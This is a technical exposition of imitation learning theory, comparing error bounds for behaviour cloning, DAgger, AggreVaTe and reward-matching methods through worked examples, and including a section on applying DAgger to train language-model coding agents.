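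**Off-policy Q matching.** In the recorded states, the learner differs from the expert only at the first step. On CLIFF, the Q-values of the two actions at that step differ by at most 100. Dividing by 2T gives 0.5, multiplying by the probability of a mistake gives 0.005, and averaging over 100 steps gives ε = 0.00005. On LOOP, the largest difference is 99, which gives ε = 0.0000495. Both LOOP learners have the same ε because the discriminator can always be the Q-function of a policy that stays in s₂.

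In on-policy Q matching, the payoff is the total the expert would lose by taking each of the learner's actions once, divided by 2T². Its maximum is μ/(2T), and ε is the payoff as a fraction of that maximum. On CLIFF, the expected total is 0.01 × 100 = 1 point, so the payoff is 0.00005. The maximum is 0.5, so ε is 0.0001.

On LOOP, the wrong first action would lose the expert 1 point. A learner that never returns then makes another 1-point mistake at each step from 2 to 99. Staying in s₂ at step 100 loses nothing, because the episode is over. The expected total is 0.01 × 99 = 0.99, and the payoff is 0.0000495. Since μ is 1, the maximum payoff is 0.005, and ε is 0.0099. For the learner that returns at once, the same calculation gives an ε of 0.0001.

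| T = 100, p = 0.01 | CLIFF | LOOP, never returns | LOOP, returns at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual loss | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Reward-matching ε | 0.005 | 0.00495 | 0.00005 |
| Reward bound, 2εT | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Off-policy Q ε | 0.00005 | 0.0000495 | 0.0000495 |
| Off-policy bound, 2εT² | 1 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Recoverability μ | 100 | 1 | 1 |
| On-policy Q ε | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 0.0001 |
| On-policy bound, εμT | 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

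A larger class of candidate rewards changes these numbers only by small constant factors. If the discriminator can use any reward between −1 and 1, it can give the top of the cliff one extreme value and the bottom the other. The reward-matching error on CLIFF is then 0.01 and the off-policy error is 0.0001, so both bounds double to 2, while the learner still loses 1 point.

### Why a smaller power of T doesn't mean a better policy

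On CLIFF, all three bounds equal the actual loss. The off-policy bound has an extra factor of T, but the off-policy error is smaller by the same factor. The two calculations describe the same policy, so we can't use the exponent of T to judge which method has produced a better policy.

Comparing methods at the same numerical ε is therefore misleading. On CLIFF, an error of 0.001 in the reward game means a wrong first action with probability 0.002 and a loss of 0.2 points. In the off-policy game, the same error means a probability of 0.2 and a loss of 20 points. An off-policy learner that reaches an error of 0.00001 loses at most 0.2 points, less than the 1 point lost by a reward-matching learner that stops at 0.005.

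The ranking of the three bounds is correct if every method reaches the same ε, but the bounds don't show how much data or computation each method needs to get there. An error of 0.001 may be far easier to reach in one game than in another. This qualifies the way the results are often summarized. Swamy and colleagues write in their conference slides that stronger feedback leads to a tighter performance bound. Swamy goes further and suggests that access to a simulator or an interactive expert is both necessary and sufficient for learning good policies.

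A learner does gain something from its own trajectories. The two LOOP learners have the same off-policy error, but for the one that returns at once, the off-policy bound is T − 1 times the actual loss, or 99 times in this example. The reward and on-policy Q-value games include the learner's behaviour in s₂, and their errors differ by a factor of about 100 between the two learners.

We could make the off-policy bound tight by restricting the discriminator to the Q-function of the learner that returns. The error would then be 0.0000005 and the bound 0.01. But choosing that function requires knowing that the learner will leave s₂, which we can't learn from the recordings.

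The error rates used earlier for cloning and DAgger share a unit and need no rescaling, but they count disagreements in different states. In the example, the cloning error is 0.0001 for all three learners, because each can make a mistake at only one of the 100 recorded steps. In the states the learner visits, the rate is still 0.0001 for the CLIFF learner and the LOOP learner that returns, but it is 0.01 for the learner that stays in s₂, because one bad first action leads to a disagreement at every later step.

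For this last learner, the cloning bound of εT² is 0.0001 × 10,000 = 1, and the DAgger bound of εμT is 0.01 × 1 × 100 = 1. The DAgger bound is linear in T but no smaller, because the error it multiplies is 100 times larger. DAgger's advantage is that the expert can correct the action in s₂ during training. If the learner then returns immediately, its error rate falls to 0.0001 and the DAgger bound falls to 0.01, while the cloning bound stays at 1.

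### Does the on-policy bound need the factor μ?

The published on-policy upper bound is of order εμT, while the lower bound is only of order εT. CLIFF shows that a better proof cannot remove μ from the upper bound. In the table, the on-policy error on CLIFF is 0.0001, so εT is 0.01, while the actual loss is 1. The loss is therefore 100 times εT, and both μ and T are 100 in this example. This ratio would be larger on a longer cliff, so no constant multiple of εT can bound the loss in every case.

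This conclusion is not in the 2021 paper, but it follows from its definitions. The published lower bound uses a learner that takes the wrong first action with probability ε. On-policy error is averaged over steps and measured as a fraction of the largest payoff, so this learner's error is only ε/T. A learner whose error is ε can go over the edge with probability εT. Its expected loss is then εT², which equals εμT because μ = T.

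The same argument works for values of μ between 1 and T. Suppose a ladder at the bottom of the cliff always brings the walker back to the top, so a wrong action loses 10 points in total, 1 for the action and 9 for the steps on the ladder. With p = 0.01, T = 100 and μ = 10, the loss is 0.1. The on-policy error is still 0.0001, so εμT is 0.1 and εT is 0.01. The factor μ is again necessary because εT is smaller than the loss.

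*Feedback in Imitation Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion with three small problems, though it states the growth rates without deriving them. Even if the expert can recover in one step, cloning can lose on the order of εT². If recovery takes k steps, DAgger's loss is on the order of εkT. If recovery is impossible, every method can lose on the order of εT². *How To Guide Your Learner* (2023) also notes that the DAgger bound becomes as large as the cloning bound when μ is on the order of T, as it is on CLIFF.

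### A mistake that no feedback can repair

Swamy and colleagues give one more lower bound, for a problem they call UNICYCLE. It has the same structure as the road with the ditch. In s₁, where the learner starts, a₁ keeps it in place and a₂ sends it for good to s₂, where each step costs 1 point. The expert always takes a₁. If the learner takes a₂ with probability κ each time it is in s₁, its expected loss is

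Σₜ κ(1 − κ)ᵗ⁻¹(T − t), summed from t = 1 to T.

The factor (1 − κ)ᵗ⁻¹ is the chance that the learner has made no earlier mistake, and T − t is the number of steps left after a mistake at step t. For κ = 0.001 and T = 100, the loss is again 4.79 points. *DAgger & Covariate Shift in IL* (Duisterhof, Truong and Agrawal, 2025) uses the simpler estimate κT(T − 1)/2, which gives 4.95. This estimate is slightly too high because a learner already in s₂ can't make the mistake again.

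The paper's κ is twice the one used here, because it sums the absolute differences between the learner's and the expert's probabilities over all actions. A learner that takes a₂ with probability 0.001 takes a₂ too often by 0.001 and a₁ too rarely by 0.001, so the paper's κ would be 0.002. If the paper's κ is 0.001, the loss is 2.44 points. Under either definition, the loss is of order κT² as long as κT is small.

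The learner errs in only one state, but it returns to that state at every step, so the loss is quadratic. In the CLIFF example above, the learner could err only at the first step, and the loss was pT.

An interactive expert doesn't change this. State s₂ has only one action, so the expert has no useful advice to give there. In s₁ the expert advises taking a₁, which the recordings already show. In LOOP, by contrast, an expert can teach the learner to leave s₂.

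The result is consistent with the linear bound for reward matching, because that bound depends on the matching error ε, not on κ. When κ = 0.001, the matching error is 0.024, as it was for the swerving car. To reduce that error to 0.001, the learner would have to take a₂ with a probability of only about 0.00004 per step, or about 0.00002 if the task lasted 200 steps. Keeping ε constant thus becomes harder as the task gets longer, and Swamy and colleagues conclude that neither reward matching nor on-policy Q matching is a sure way to get linear error on such problems.

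Duisterhof and colleagues compare walking across a flat field with walking along a narrow ridge. In both cases, each step has a 10% chance of being wrong. If a wrong step on the field loses the walker at most 1 point, the average loss over 100 steps is at most 10 points. On a ridge with the rewards of UNICYCLE, the walker stays up for about 10 steps on average and loses about 90 points.

Swamy and colleagues also write that, for some problems in which μ is of order T, no algorithm can avoid quadratic compounding. The UNICYCLE calculation supports this only for a fixed κ. If more data or a better model makes κ shrink as 1/T, the loss grows only linearly, and if κ shrinks as 1/T², the loss stops growing with the horizon.

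## When does asking the expert about the learner's own states keep the error linear?

On LOOP, DAgger can teach the learner to leave s₂ because it asks the expert about the states the learner reaches, not only those in the recordings. Ross and colleagues proved that the loss then grows linearly with T, provided that correcting a mistake adds little loss and that the learner has a policy that can reproduce the expert's answers.

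### How DAgger works

1. The expert drives a few episodes, and the learner trains on the recorded states and actions, as in behaviour cloning.
2. The learner drives, and the program records every state it reaches.
3. The expert names the action it would have taken in each of those states. The answers have no effect on the drive itself, which follows the learner's actions.
4. The program adds the new pairs to all the earlier ones, retrains the policy on the whole collection and returns to step 2.

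After a set number of rounds, DAgger keeps the policy that did best in validation and uses it for every step of the episode. Forward training, an older method, learns a separate policy for each step, so an episode of 1,000 steps requires 1,000 policies and training can't stop early.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on a kart racing game whose track floats in space. A human expert supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 labelled images. After 15 rounds the kart no longer fell off. Cloning did not improve with more laps, because the expert's laps were nearly identical and contained no recoveries. In Super Mario Bros., the cloned player often got stuck against obstacles. The expert, a planning algorithm, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle, so its recordings contained no examples of getting past one from close up. DAgger's player also got stuck in early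 rounds, but the expert then supplied actions for those states, and the player learned from them how to get free.

### From average loss to a final policy

The states in DAgger's data change whenever the policy does, so a low training error doesn't guarantee a low error on the next drive. Ross and colleagues deal with this by treating the rounds as a no-regret learning problem. Let πᵢ be the policy that drives in round i. For any policy π, define

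ℓᵢ(π) = the probability that π disagrees with the expert, averaged over the states that πᵢ visits.

Then ℓᵢ(πᵢ) is the error rate of πᵢ on its own states, which is the ε that the bound εμT requires. The program must choose πᵢ before it sees those states. A no-regret algorithm nevertheless guarantees that

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(πᵢ) ≤ min over π of (1/N) Σᵢ ℓᵢ(π) + γ,

where γ approaches 0 as the number of rounds N grows. Write ε_fit for the minimum on the right, which is the error of the best single policy on the states from all rounds together. At least one of the N policies does no worse than the average on the left, so its error on its own states is at most ε_fit + γ. By the performance difference lemma,

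J(π_E) − J(π) ≤ μT(ε_fit + γ).

If one policy handles all the collected states well, a no-regret learner can't keep reaching new states and making new mistakes there. If it did, its average loss would stay above that policy's loss, which contradicts the no-regret property.

Retraining on all earlier data has this property if the loss is strongly convex (roughly, bowl-shaped with a single lowest point). The number of disagreements isn't strongly convex, so the proof uses a smoother loss that is always at least as large as that number. γ then falls roughly as 1/N, so about μT rounds, up to logarithmic factors, reduce μTγ to a constant. This count assumes unlimited driving in every round. With a fixed number of episodes per round, the proof needs on the order of μ²T² rounds.

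Other no-regret algorithms give similar guarantees. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) notes that people often use gradient descent instead of retraining from scratch when the policy is complex and there is a lot of data. But a neural network's loss is not convex in its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover most modern uses of DAgger.

Early policies can reach states that no competent driver would, which wastes the expert's time. DAgger can therefore let the expert take each step with probability βᵢ while collecting data in round i. The resulting distribution of states differs from the learner's own by at most 2Tβᵢ in total, so the guarantee requires the average of the βᵢ to go to 0. In the Mario game, halving βᵢ each round gave an average distance of 3,030, compared with 2,980 when the learner played alone after the first round. Reducing βᵢ more slowly, by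 a tenth each round, delayed learning.

### AggreVaTe and the cost of a mistake

DAgger counts all disagreements with the expert equally, regardless of their consequences. AggreVaTe instead uses the expert's cost-to-go, the total cost the expert incurs from a given step to the end of the episode. In each episode, the learner acts until a randomly chosen step and tries an action there, and then the expert takes over until the end. AggreVaTe records the resulting cost and trains the policy to prefer actions with low recorded costs.

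Ross and Bagnell prove that the imitation gap is then at most

T(ε_class + ε_regret) + a term of order Q_max · T log T / N.

Here ε_class is the extra cost per step of the best available policy, compared with the best action in each state according to the expert's cost-to-go. The average regret ε_regret corresponds to γ. Swamy and colleagues equate Q_max, the largest possible cost-to-go, with μ, but in this theorem Q_max appears explicitly only in the term that vanishes as N grows.

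The main term has no factor μ because ε_class already measures the points lost to mistakes. For example, suppose the CLIFF learner steps over the edge with probability 0.01 at the start of 100 steps. Its error rate is 0.0001 and its mistake loses 100 points, so it loses an average of 0.01 points per step. Multiplying by T gives its actual expected loss of 1 point. If some mistakes are unavoidable, AggreVaTe can therefore choose those that lose fewer points.

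But AggreVaTe needs much more from the expert than DAgger does. DAgger gets a label for every step of an episode, while AggreVaTe gets only the cost of one action in one state, and the expert has to finish the episode to measure it.

### What recoverability measures

Swamy and colleagues define μ as an upper bound on |f(s, a) − f(s, π_E)| for every state, every action and every function f in F_E. They also give a sufficient condition, which is that after any single action the expert needs at most k steps, including that one, to return to the distribution of states it would otherwise have been in. Only k rewards can then differ, so they set μ to k. But rewards between −1 and 1 can differ by as much as 2, so the safe value is 2k.

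The bound εμT grows linearly with T if μ stays fixed, and quadratically if μ grows in proportion to T. With ε = 0.001 and T = 100, the bound is 0.1 points for μ = 1, 1 point for μ = 10 and 10 points for μ = 100. If T doubles and μ stays at 1 or 10, the bound doubles to 0.2 or 2. On CLIFF, μ doubles along with T, so the bound rises from 10 to 40.

### One-sided and two-sided versions

Ross and colleagues limit only how much worse an action can be than the expert's. Foster and colleagues do the same with

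μ = max over s, a and t of max{ 0, Qᴱₜ(s, π_E) − Qᴱₜ(s, a) },

where Qᴱ is the expert's Q-function for the true reward. Suppose an expert overlooks a shortcut worth 30 points, and every other deviation costs at most 1. The one-sided μ is 1, whereas the definition with absolute values gives at least 30. The smaller number is enough for the DAgger bound, because a learner that takes the shortcut only narrows the gap.

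Swamy and colleagues can't drop the absolute value, because their class contains the negative of each function, and under the negated reward the shortcut loses 30 points. The DAgger proof avoids this problem because it treats one reward at a time, and its disagreement count doesn't depend on the reward. The bound therefore holds for the true reward with that reward's own one-sided μ, even though the learner never knows either one.

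Li and Zhang (2024), in *Agnostic Interactive Imitation Learning*, define the one-sided constant μ using the training loss: the extra cost of an action a must be at most μ times its loss ℓ(a, π_E(s)). If ℓ is 1 for any disagreement and 0 otherwise, this is the usual definition. For steering angles, ℓ can be the distance between the learner's angle and the expert's, so a tiny deviation gives a small loss instead of a loss of 1.

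Foster and colleagues also use a signed constant, μ̃, for experts who choose their actions at random. Their bound for these experts depends on σ², the expected sum of the squared advantages of the expert's own actions. If no advantage exceeds μ̃ in either direction, σ² is at most μ̃²T. The one-sided μ doesn't limit σ² in the same way. Suppose an expert makes a single decision, picking an action worth 100 points with probability 0.01 and one worth nothing otherwise. The expert's average is 1 point, so the two advantages are 99 and −1. The one-sided μ is 1, but σ² is 0.01 × 99² + 0.99 × 1² = 99.

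### When the bound is loose

All these constants describe the worst possible action, however unlikely the learner is to take it. Suppose the road has a ditch only at one bend, which the car reaches at step 10 of 100. Everywhere else it has a shoulder, from which the car returns after one step. A swerve at the bend would lose 90 points, so μ is 90. A learner that never errs at the bend but swerves with probability 0.01 at every other step loses about 1 point on average, while the bound εμT is almost 90.

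Ross and colleagues take their maximum only over states the learner reaches with positive probability, so a cliff on a road the learner never takes doesn't count. This restriction doesn't lower the maximum here, because the car does pass the bend and the maximum covers every action available there. AggreVaTe's ε_class would be small in this example, because it weights each mistake by its cost and by how often the learner makes it.

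A single candidate reward can also raise the two-sided μ, as in the smooth-steering example above. So a large μ means only that a low disagreement rate isn't enough to rule out a large loss. DAgger may still do well on a particular problem.

### DAeQuIL and the forest

DAgger's fixed loss can also score a bad action as closer to the expert's behaviour than a good one. If the expert swerves 30 degrees left or right around a tree equally often, flying straight into it has a mean squared error of 900, while always turning right has an error of 1,800. More expert answers don't help a learner that minimizes squared error, because it averages those too.

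DAeQuIL keeps DAgger's loop but finds a new loss in each round. It starts with a cloned policy, runs that policy, and collects the expert's actions in the same states. A discriminator then finds the function f that best separates the learner's actions from the expert's. DAeQuIL stores f with that round's states and retrains the policy to reduce the differences in all rounds so far, measuring each round's difference with that round's f. A cloning loss and a regularizer keep the policy from changing too abruptly.

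In the forest experiment, Swamy and colleagues gave the discriminator a warning that a tree is directly ahead and the absolute change in heading. When the warning is on, the expert's change in heading is large whichever way it turns (30 degrees in the example above, compared with 0 for a drone that flies straight). DAeQuIL's drone therefore learned to swerve, and it got much further than DAgger's.

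This advantage depended on hand-picked quantities that reflected what the operator cared about, and on a DAgger baseline trained to match the average action. A policy that could represent both turns and was trained with a different loss might not have crashed. On a simulated rocket landing where cloning already came close to the expert, DAeQuIL and DAgger performed about equally well.

The no-regret argument for DAeQuIL has the same two terms as DAgger's. If the learner can't represent the expert, the argument also needs the earlier assumption that some policy π′ in the class nearly matches the expert's moments on the states each policy in the class visits. Solving the on-policy game directly would require π′ to nearly match them only on the states it visits itself.

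### DAgger for language-model agents

*Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (Li, Qiang and colleagues, 2026) uses DAgger to train language models to fix bugs in real software projects. A state is the history of the task so far, including tool outputs. An action is one turn, in which the model may reason and then, for example, search the code or edit a file. The students are Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, and the teacher is a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model specialized in code.

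In each of five rounds, the program collected attempts at 512 tasks. At every turn, a random draw decided whether the teacher or the student acted, but the teacher labeled every turn. The teacher took 100% of the turns in the first round, 80% in the second and 60% from then on. The program removed attempts that ended without a valid submission from each new batch, and the student then trained on the rest for three passes.

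The table gives the share of tasks solved on 466 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public benchmark of real GitHub issues, and on 100 tasks held out from the training collection.

| Training method | 4B, SWE-bench Verified | 4B, held out | 8B, SWE-bench Verified | 8B, held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 11.2% | 5% | 7.7% | 2% |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | 11.6% | 8% | 8.2% | 4% |
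| Cloning successful teacher runs | 22.9% | 15% | 23.4% | 12% |
| On-policy distillation | 23.4% | 16% | 26.2% | 16% |
| Student starts, teacher finishes | 24.5% | 16% | 27.3% | 17% |
| DAgger-style mixing | 27.3% | 17% | 29.8% | 19% |

On SWE-bench Verified, the lead over on-policy distillation is about 18 tasks for the smaller student and 17 for the larger. On the held-out set, it is one task for the smaller student and three for the larger, too few to mean much. The variant in which the teacher finishes uses AggreVaTe's handover but not its cost-to-go, because the student still learns from the teacher's actions.

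The clearest sign that DAgger corrected the mismatch in states is how closely the student's word-by-word probabilities matched the teacher's when the student worked alone. Li and colleagues measured this gap for the 4B student using a standard divergence. For the cloned student, the divergence fell from about 0.27 to 0.10, then rose to 0.126 as training continued. With DAgger-style mixing, it stayed near 0.10. Mixing also helped early in training. After about 3,000 samples, the DAgger-style student solved 20% of a 100-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 13% for on-policy distillation, whose data came entirely from a weak student's attempts.

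These results don't test the linear bound. The experiments didn't vary the horizon, and the teacher's share never fell below 60%, whereas the theorem requires it to approach 0. The student has to control every turn after training, but with a 60% teacher share, its chance of controlling ten given turns in a row during training is 0.4¹⁰, or about 1 in 10,000.

### What the expert's answers cost

The kart player stopped falling after about 15,000 human steering labels. The Mario experiments used 5,000 labels per round for 20 rounds, which was practical because the expert was a program. A language-model teacher is also a program. Li and colleagues need only its text, not its internal probabilities, so the teacher could be a model behind a commercial interface. The teacher still has to produce an answer for every turn of every attempt, and they list the cost of running it as a limitation of their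 method.

Whether the labels are worth collecting depends on how well cloning would do with the same number. Li and Zhang compare upper bounds on the number of labels needed to bring the part of the gap due to limited data below α points. If we ignore factors for the number of actions and the size of the policy class, the bound is of order μ²T²/α² for their interactive algorithm and T⁴/α² for cloning. For T = 100 and μ = 10, the interactive bound is 100 times smaller. If μ equals T, the two bounds are the same.

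Both counts are upper bounds, so their ratio does not prove a saving. Foster and colleagues find that interaction does not generally improve on cloning with a logarithmic loss when the policy class contains the expert and shares parameters across steps.

### When no available policy fits the expert

The term ε_fit in DAgger's bound is 0 if the expert is deterministic and belongs to the learner's policy class. In the agnostic setting, where the expert may be outside that class, ε_fit can be large, and it depends on the states the learner visited during training. Nobody can calculate it in advance without further assumptions.

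A low regret can even lead to the wrong policy. In Li and Zhang's skiing example, the expert takes a fast route, makes a difficult turn and loses no points. The learner has only two policies. The cautious policy takes an easy route from the start and loses 1 point in total. The bold policy follows the expert at first, misses the turn and loses 1 point for every remaining step, or 99 points when T is 100.

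The two policies differ only at the top of the mountain, where the bold one agrees with the expert. The bold policy therefore has the lower loss in every round, whichever states the learner visited, and a no-regret algorithm must choose it almost every time. DAgger's bound still holds. The bold policy makes its mistake in one of 100 states and μ is 99, so the bound is 0.01 × 99 × 100 = 99.

Using the expert's cost-to-go doesn't help, because it assumes the expert skis the rest of the route, so the fast route has zero cost. Ross and Bagnell illustrate the same weakness of AggreVaTe with a short road between cliffs that only the expert can drive.

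The example also shows how strong DAeQuIL's assumption is. The cautious policy's actions would lower the expert's score by only 1 point in the states that policy visits, but by 100 in the states the bold policy visits, because the cautious policy would miss the turn there too.

Li and Zhang's algorithm, MFTPL-P, makes the regret small for any finite policy class. It requires samples from a distribution that covers the states any policy might visit, and a subroutine that finds the policy with the fewest errors on a dataset. In each round, it trains an ensemble of policies on the expert's labels plus some randomly labelled states. A simpler version, Bootstrap-DAgger, doesn't need the covering distribution and trains each policy in the ensemble on a random resample of the collected data.

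Li and Zhang tested both on four simulated robots, with 50 new labels per round. With an ensemble of five policies, Bootstrap-DAgger took about twice as long to run as DAgger and outperformed it in every case but one, where the two were about equal. Its advantage was especially clear when the policy networks were too small to represent the expert. On two of the robots, they traced the gain to better data, because a single policy trained on the ensemble's data did as well as the ensemble, while an ensemble trained on DAgger's data did no better than DAgger.

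Reducing the regret doesn't reduce ε_fit, and would only make the skier settle on the bold policy sooner. Finding the best policy in the class is still an open problem. Li and Zhang believe that, without further assumptions about the expert, it may be as hard as reinforcement learning with an arbitrary policy class, for which there are only limited positive results.

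## What does reward matching pay for its linear bound?

DAgger's loss stays linear in the horizon only if an expert answers queries during training and can recover quickly from the learner's mistakes. Reward matching can use recordings of the expert instead of live answers, and its bound of 2εT has no recoverability constant. But the learner has to practise in the environment until ε is small, and in the worst case the practice needed grows exponentially with the horizon.

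### How the two players alternate

A reward-matching method repeats two steps. The discriminator compares the learner's trajectories with the expert's and produces a reward that scores the expert higher. The learner then trains in the environment with ordinary reinforcement learning to earn more of that reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes most inverse reinforcement learning algorithms as a loop of two such steps.

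GAIL is the best-known example. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, used a neural network D as the discriminator, where D(s, a) estimates the probability that a state-action pair came from the learner and not the expert. Each round has three steps:

1. The learner runs its current policy and records the pairs it visits.
2. D takes one gradient step towards telling these pairs from the expert's.
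3. The learner changes its policy slightly to lower its expected total of log D(s, a), with a limit on how far the policy may move.

The learner minimises log D, which is −0.11 for a pair that D rates at 0.9 and −2.30 for one that D rates at 0.1, so it moves towards pairs that look like the expert's. Once D can't tell the learner's pairs from the expert's and rates every pair at 0.5, log D is the same for all pairs and the learner can't lower it by changing its behaviour.

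On a simulated humanoid, GAIL matched the expert with every number of demonstrations tested, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning needed fewer demonstrations than GAIL on Reacher, a simpler arm task. GAIL also needed about as much practice as the algorithm that had trained the experts from the true reward, so the demonstrations replaced the reward function but didn't shorten the search for a good policy. Ho and Ermon suggested starting from a cloned policy to speed up learning.

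### AdRIL's kernel reward

GAIL has to train its discriminator alongside the policy. AdRIL instead computes its discriminator from a formula, using a kernel K that measures how similar two state-action pairs are. K can be 1 for identical pairs and 0 otherwise in a problem with finitely many states, or a Gaussian that decreases smoothly with the distance between the pairs in a continuous problem.

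The discriminator wants a function f with a high total along the learner's trajectories and a low total along the expert's. Among functions built from K, the fastest way to raise f at a given pair is to add a bump centred on that pair. The steepest step therefore adds a bump at every pair the learner visited and subtracts one at every pair the expert visited. AdRIL averages these steps over all rounds so far and gives the learner −f as its reward:

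reward(s, a) = average over expert trajectories of Σₜ K((sₜ, aₜ), (s, a)) − average over the learner's past trajectories of the same sum.

With the 0-or-1 kernel, the reward for a pair is how often the expert visits it per episode, minus how often the learner has visited it so far. The learner then looks for a policy that earns high reward while keeping its actions as random as possible.

*SQIL* (2019) uses a simpler, fixed reward of 1 for taking a demonstrated action in a demonstrated state and 0 for anything else. The method needs only small changes to standard reinforcement learning code, and the paper shows that it amounts to behaviour cloning with an added term that encourages imitation over long stretches.

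A fixed reward can fail to reflect how often the expert takes each action. Suppose a car starts each 100-step episode at a junction, where the expert waits for one step on average and then drives off. The demonstrations include both waiting and going, so under SQIL's reward a car that waits for all 100 steps earns 100 points, the same as the expert. Under AdRIL's reward, waiting now earns 1 − 100 = −99, because the expert waits once per episode on average and this car has waited 100 times. Going earns 1, and each step on the road beyond the junction earns 98 if we treat that road as a single state, so the car's next policy will drive off.

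In the 2021 tests, Swamy and colleagues trained AdRIL, GAIL and SQIL for 500,000 environment steps each, with five expert trajectories on HalfCheetah and 20 on Ant. AdRIL outperformed GAIL and avoided the sudden collapse in performance seen in SQIL. On HalfCheetah, it also reached a strong policy with far less data than cloning.

AdRIL needed careful tuning to achieve this. Swamy and colleagues tried six intervals between reward updates, from 1,250 to 50,000 steps, and chose the shortest. On Ant, they also drew half of the training samples from the expert's data, a change that can badly hurt performance on other tasks. At 1,250 steps per reward, the learner trained on about 400 rewards and had little time to adapt to each. The method's theory assumes that the learner finds the best response to every reward, and finding those responses is what can take exponential work.

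### Why the search can be exponential

The linear bound applies to a learner that has already reached a small matching error. Swamy and colleagues use a problem called TREE to show how hard it can be to reach one. At each of T steps, the learner chooses one of |A| actions, and no two sequences of actions lead to the same state. The expert always takes the rightmost branch. A learner that must choose a whole trajectory at once has |A|^T options.

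With four actions and 20 steps, there are 4²⁰ (about 1.1 trillion) sequences. A simulator that runs a million attempts per second would need almost 13 days to try them all. For 30 steps, it would need about 36,500 years.

The same problem is small for a Q-matching method. The recordings contain the expert's state at each level of the tree, and the learner only has to choose among the four actions there, which makes 4 × 20 = 80 options in total. On-policy Q matching has a similar advantage if it works on a fixed history of states, as DAgger does.

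Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2023) turned the example into a lower bound in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without Reinforcement Learning*. In their version, each candidate reward is 1 at a single endpoint of the tree and 0 elsewhere. Standard reward-matching algorithms then need on the order of |A|^T steps of practice to find a policy that loses less than half the available reward. Every attempt scores zero until the learner reaches the right endpoint, so a failed attempt gives no hint about which branch to try next. The bound holds for both the primal and dual versions of the game.

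The learner may also have to search more than once. In an example from *The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the discriminator puts 1 point on the expert's endpoint and another on an unrelated endpoint. If the learner finds the unrelated one, the discriminator can move that point elsewhere in the next round, and the learner has to search again.

Behaviour cloning solves the tree with one demonstration, because the recording shows which branch to take at every level, so imitation itself isn't exponentially hard in these examples. The number of attempts a reward-matching learner needs also depends on which rewards the discriminator can produce. AdRIL's first reward, with the 0-or-1 kernel, gives a point for every correct branch along the expert's path. The learner could settle one level at a time, with at most four tries per level, and finish within 80 attempts.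 The number of attempts grows exponentially when rewards are sparse and the learner searches without using the expert's path.

### Starting from the expert's states

The 2023 paper reduces the search by starting the learner in states from the demonstrations. Its first algorithm, MMDP (moment matching by dynamic programming), works backwards from the end of the episode. It places the learner in a state that the expert reached at the last step and trains a policy for that step. It then moves one step earlier, where the learner tries an action and follows the policies it has already trained to the end. On the tree, the learner compares only four branches each time, because it has a trained policy for every step below them.

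MMDP produces a separate policy for every step, which is awkward for long tasks. A second algorithm, NRMM (no-regret moment matching), trains one policy for the whole episode. It picks a random step, places the learner in one of the expert's states from that step, tries a random action and lets the current policy finish the episode.

Up to logarithmic factors, MMDP needs on the order of T³|A|²/ε² steps of practice to train the policy for a single time step to error ε, and T⁴|A|²/ε² to train all T policies. The exponential term is gone, but the bound on the imitation gap is now ε̄T², where ε̄ is the average error over the expert's states.

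The square arises for the same reason as in off-policy Q matching on CLIFF. If the learner can go over the edge only at the first of 100 steps, MMDP measures no error at the other 99, because it always restarts the learner at the top. The average error is then 100 times smaller than it would be from the normal start, so the learner has to reduce it much further to get the same guarantee.

To guarantee a loss of at most α points, ε̄ has to be α/T². Putting this into the practice bound gives a total of order T⁸|A|²/α². Doubling the horizon multiplies this total by 256, which is a large increase but much smaller than the increase for exhaustive search. On the four-action tree, going from 20 to 40 steps multiplies the number of sequences to search by 1.1 trillion.

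Since cloning also has a quadratic bound and needs no practice at all, it isn't obvious what resets gain. Swamy and colleagues answer with a grid of three rows, where the learner earns reward for staying in the top two. The expert stays in the middle row. Suppose the learner's policy for step 2 slips down a row with probability 0.01, and its later policies always go straight. Cloning chooses to go straight at step 1, as the expert did, and loses about 1 point over 100 steps. MMDP tries the alternatives and sees what its own later policies do next. It moves up at step 1, so a slip only takes it back to the middle row, and it loses nothing. (This works if the discriminator has no reward that penalizes the top row.)

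FILTER, the practical algorithm in the paper, resets the learner to an expert state with probability α and otherwise lets it play from the beginning. Its bound is the smaller of ε̄T² and ε_RL·T, where ε_RL is the error when the learner starts from the beginning. The bound doesn't guarantee that either error will be small. Swamy and colleagues say it is difficult to prove more, because good performance on a mixture of starting states doesn't ensure good performance on either kind.

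In experiments with 25 demonstrations, FILTER found strong policies much faster than standard reward matching on four of five tasks. On the three walking tasks, which had random disturbances, an equal mix of resets and ordinary starts worked better than resets alone. On the other two tasks, mazes that a four-legged robot had to cross, resetting every time worked best. The maze results are weaker evidence for resets than they first appeared because, according to *Hybrid Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ren, Swamy and colleagues, 2024), the strongest of them also relied on mixing expert data into training. The 2023 paper didn't mention this.

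Resets also require an environment that can start in any chosen state. Many simulators can do this, but a household robot can't return to the middle of a task with every object back in its place.

### Mixing expert data into practice

Ren and colleagues avoid resets by changing what the learner has to achieve in each round. A standard method looks for the best policy under the current reward, even if that policy behaves nothing like the expert. But the learner only needs to do as well as the expert. If it does so on average over N rounds, its average policy π̄ satisfies

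J(π_E) − J(π̄) ≤ Reg_π/N + T·Reg_f/N.

Here Reg_π is the expert's total lead over the learner, measured in each round with that round's reward, and Reg_f is the discriminator's regret per time step. The expert's average lead under the true reward is at most its average lead under the single reward that makes that lead largest. A no-regret discriminator chooses rewards that give the expert nearly as large an average lead, so if the lead was small under those rewards, it must also be small under the true reward.

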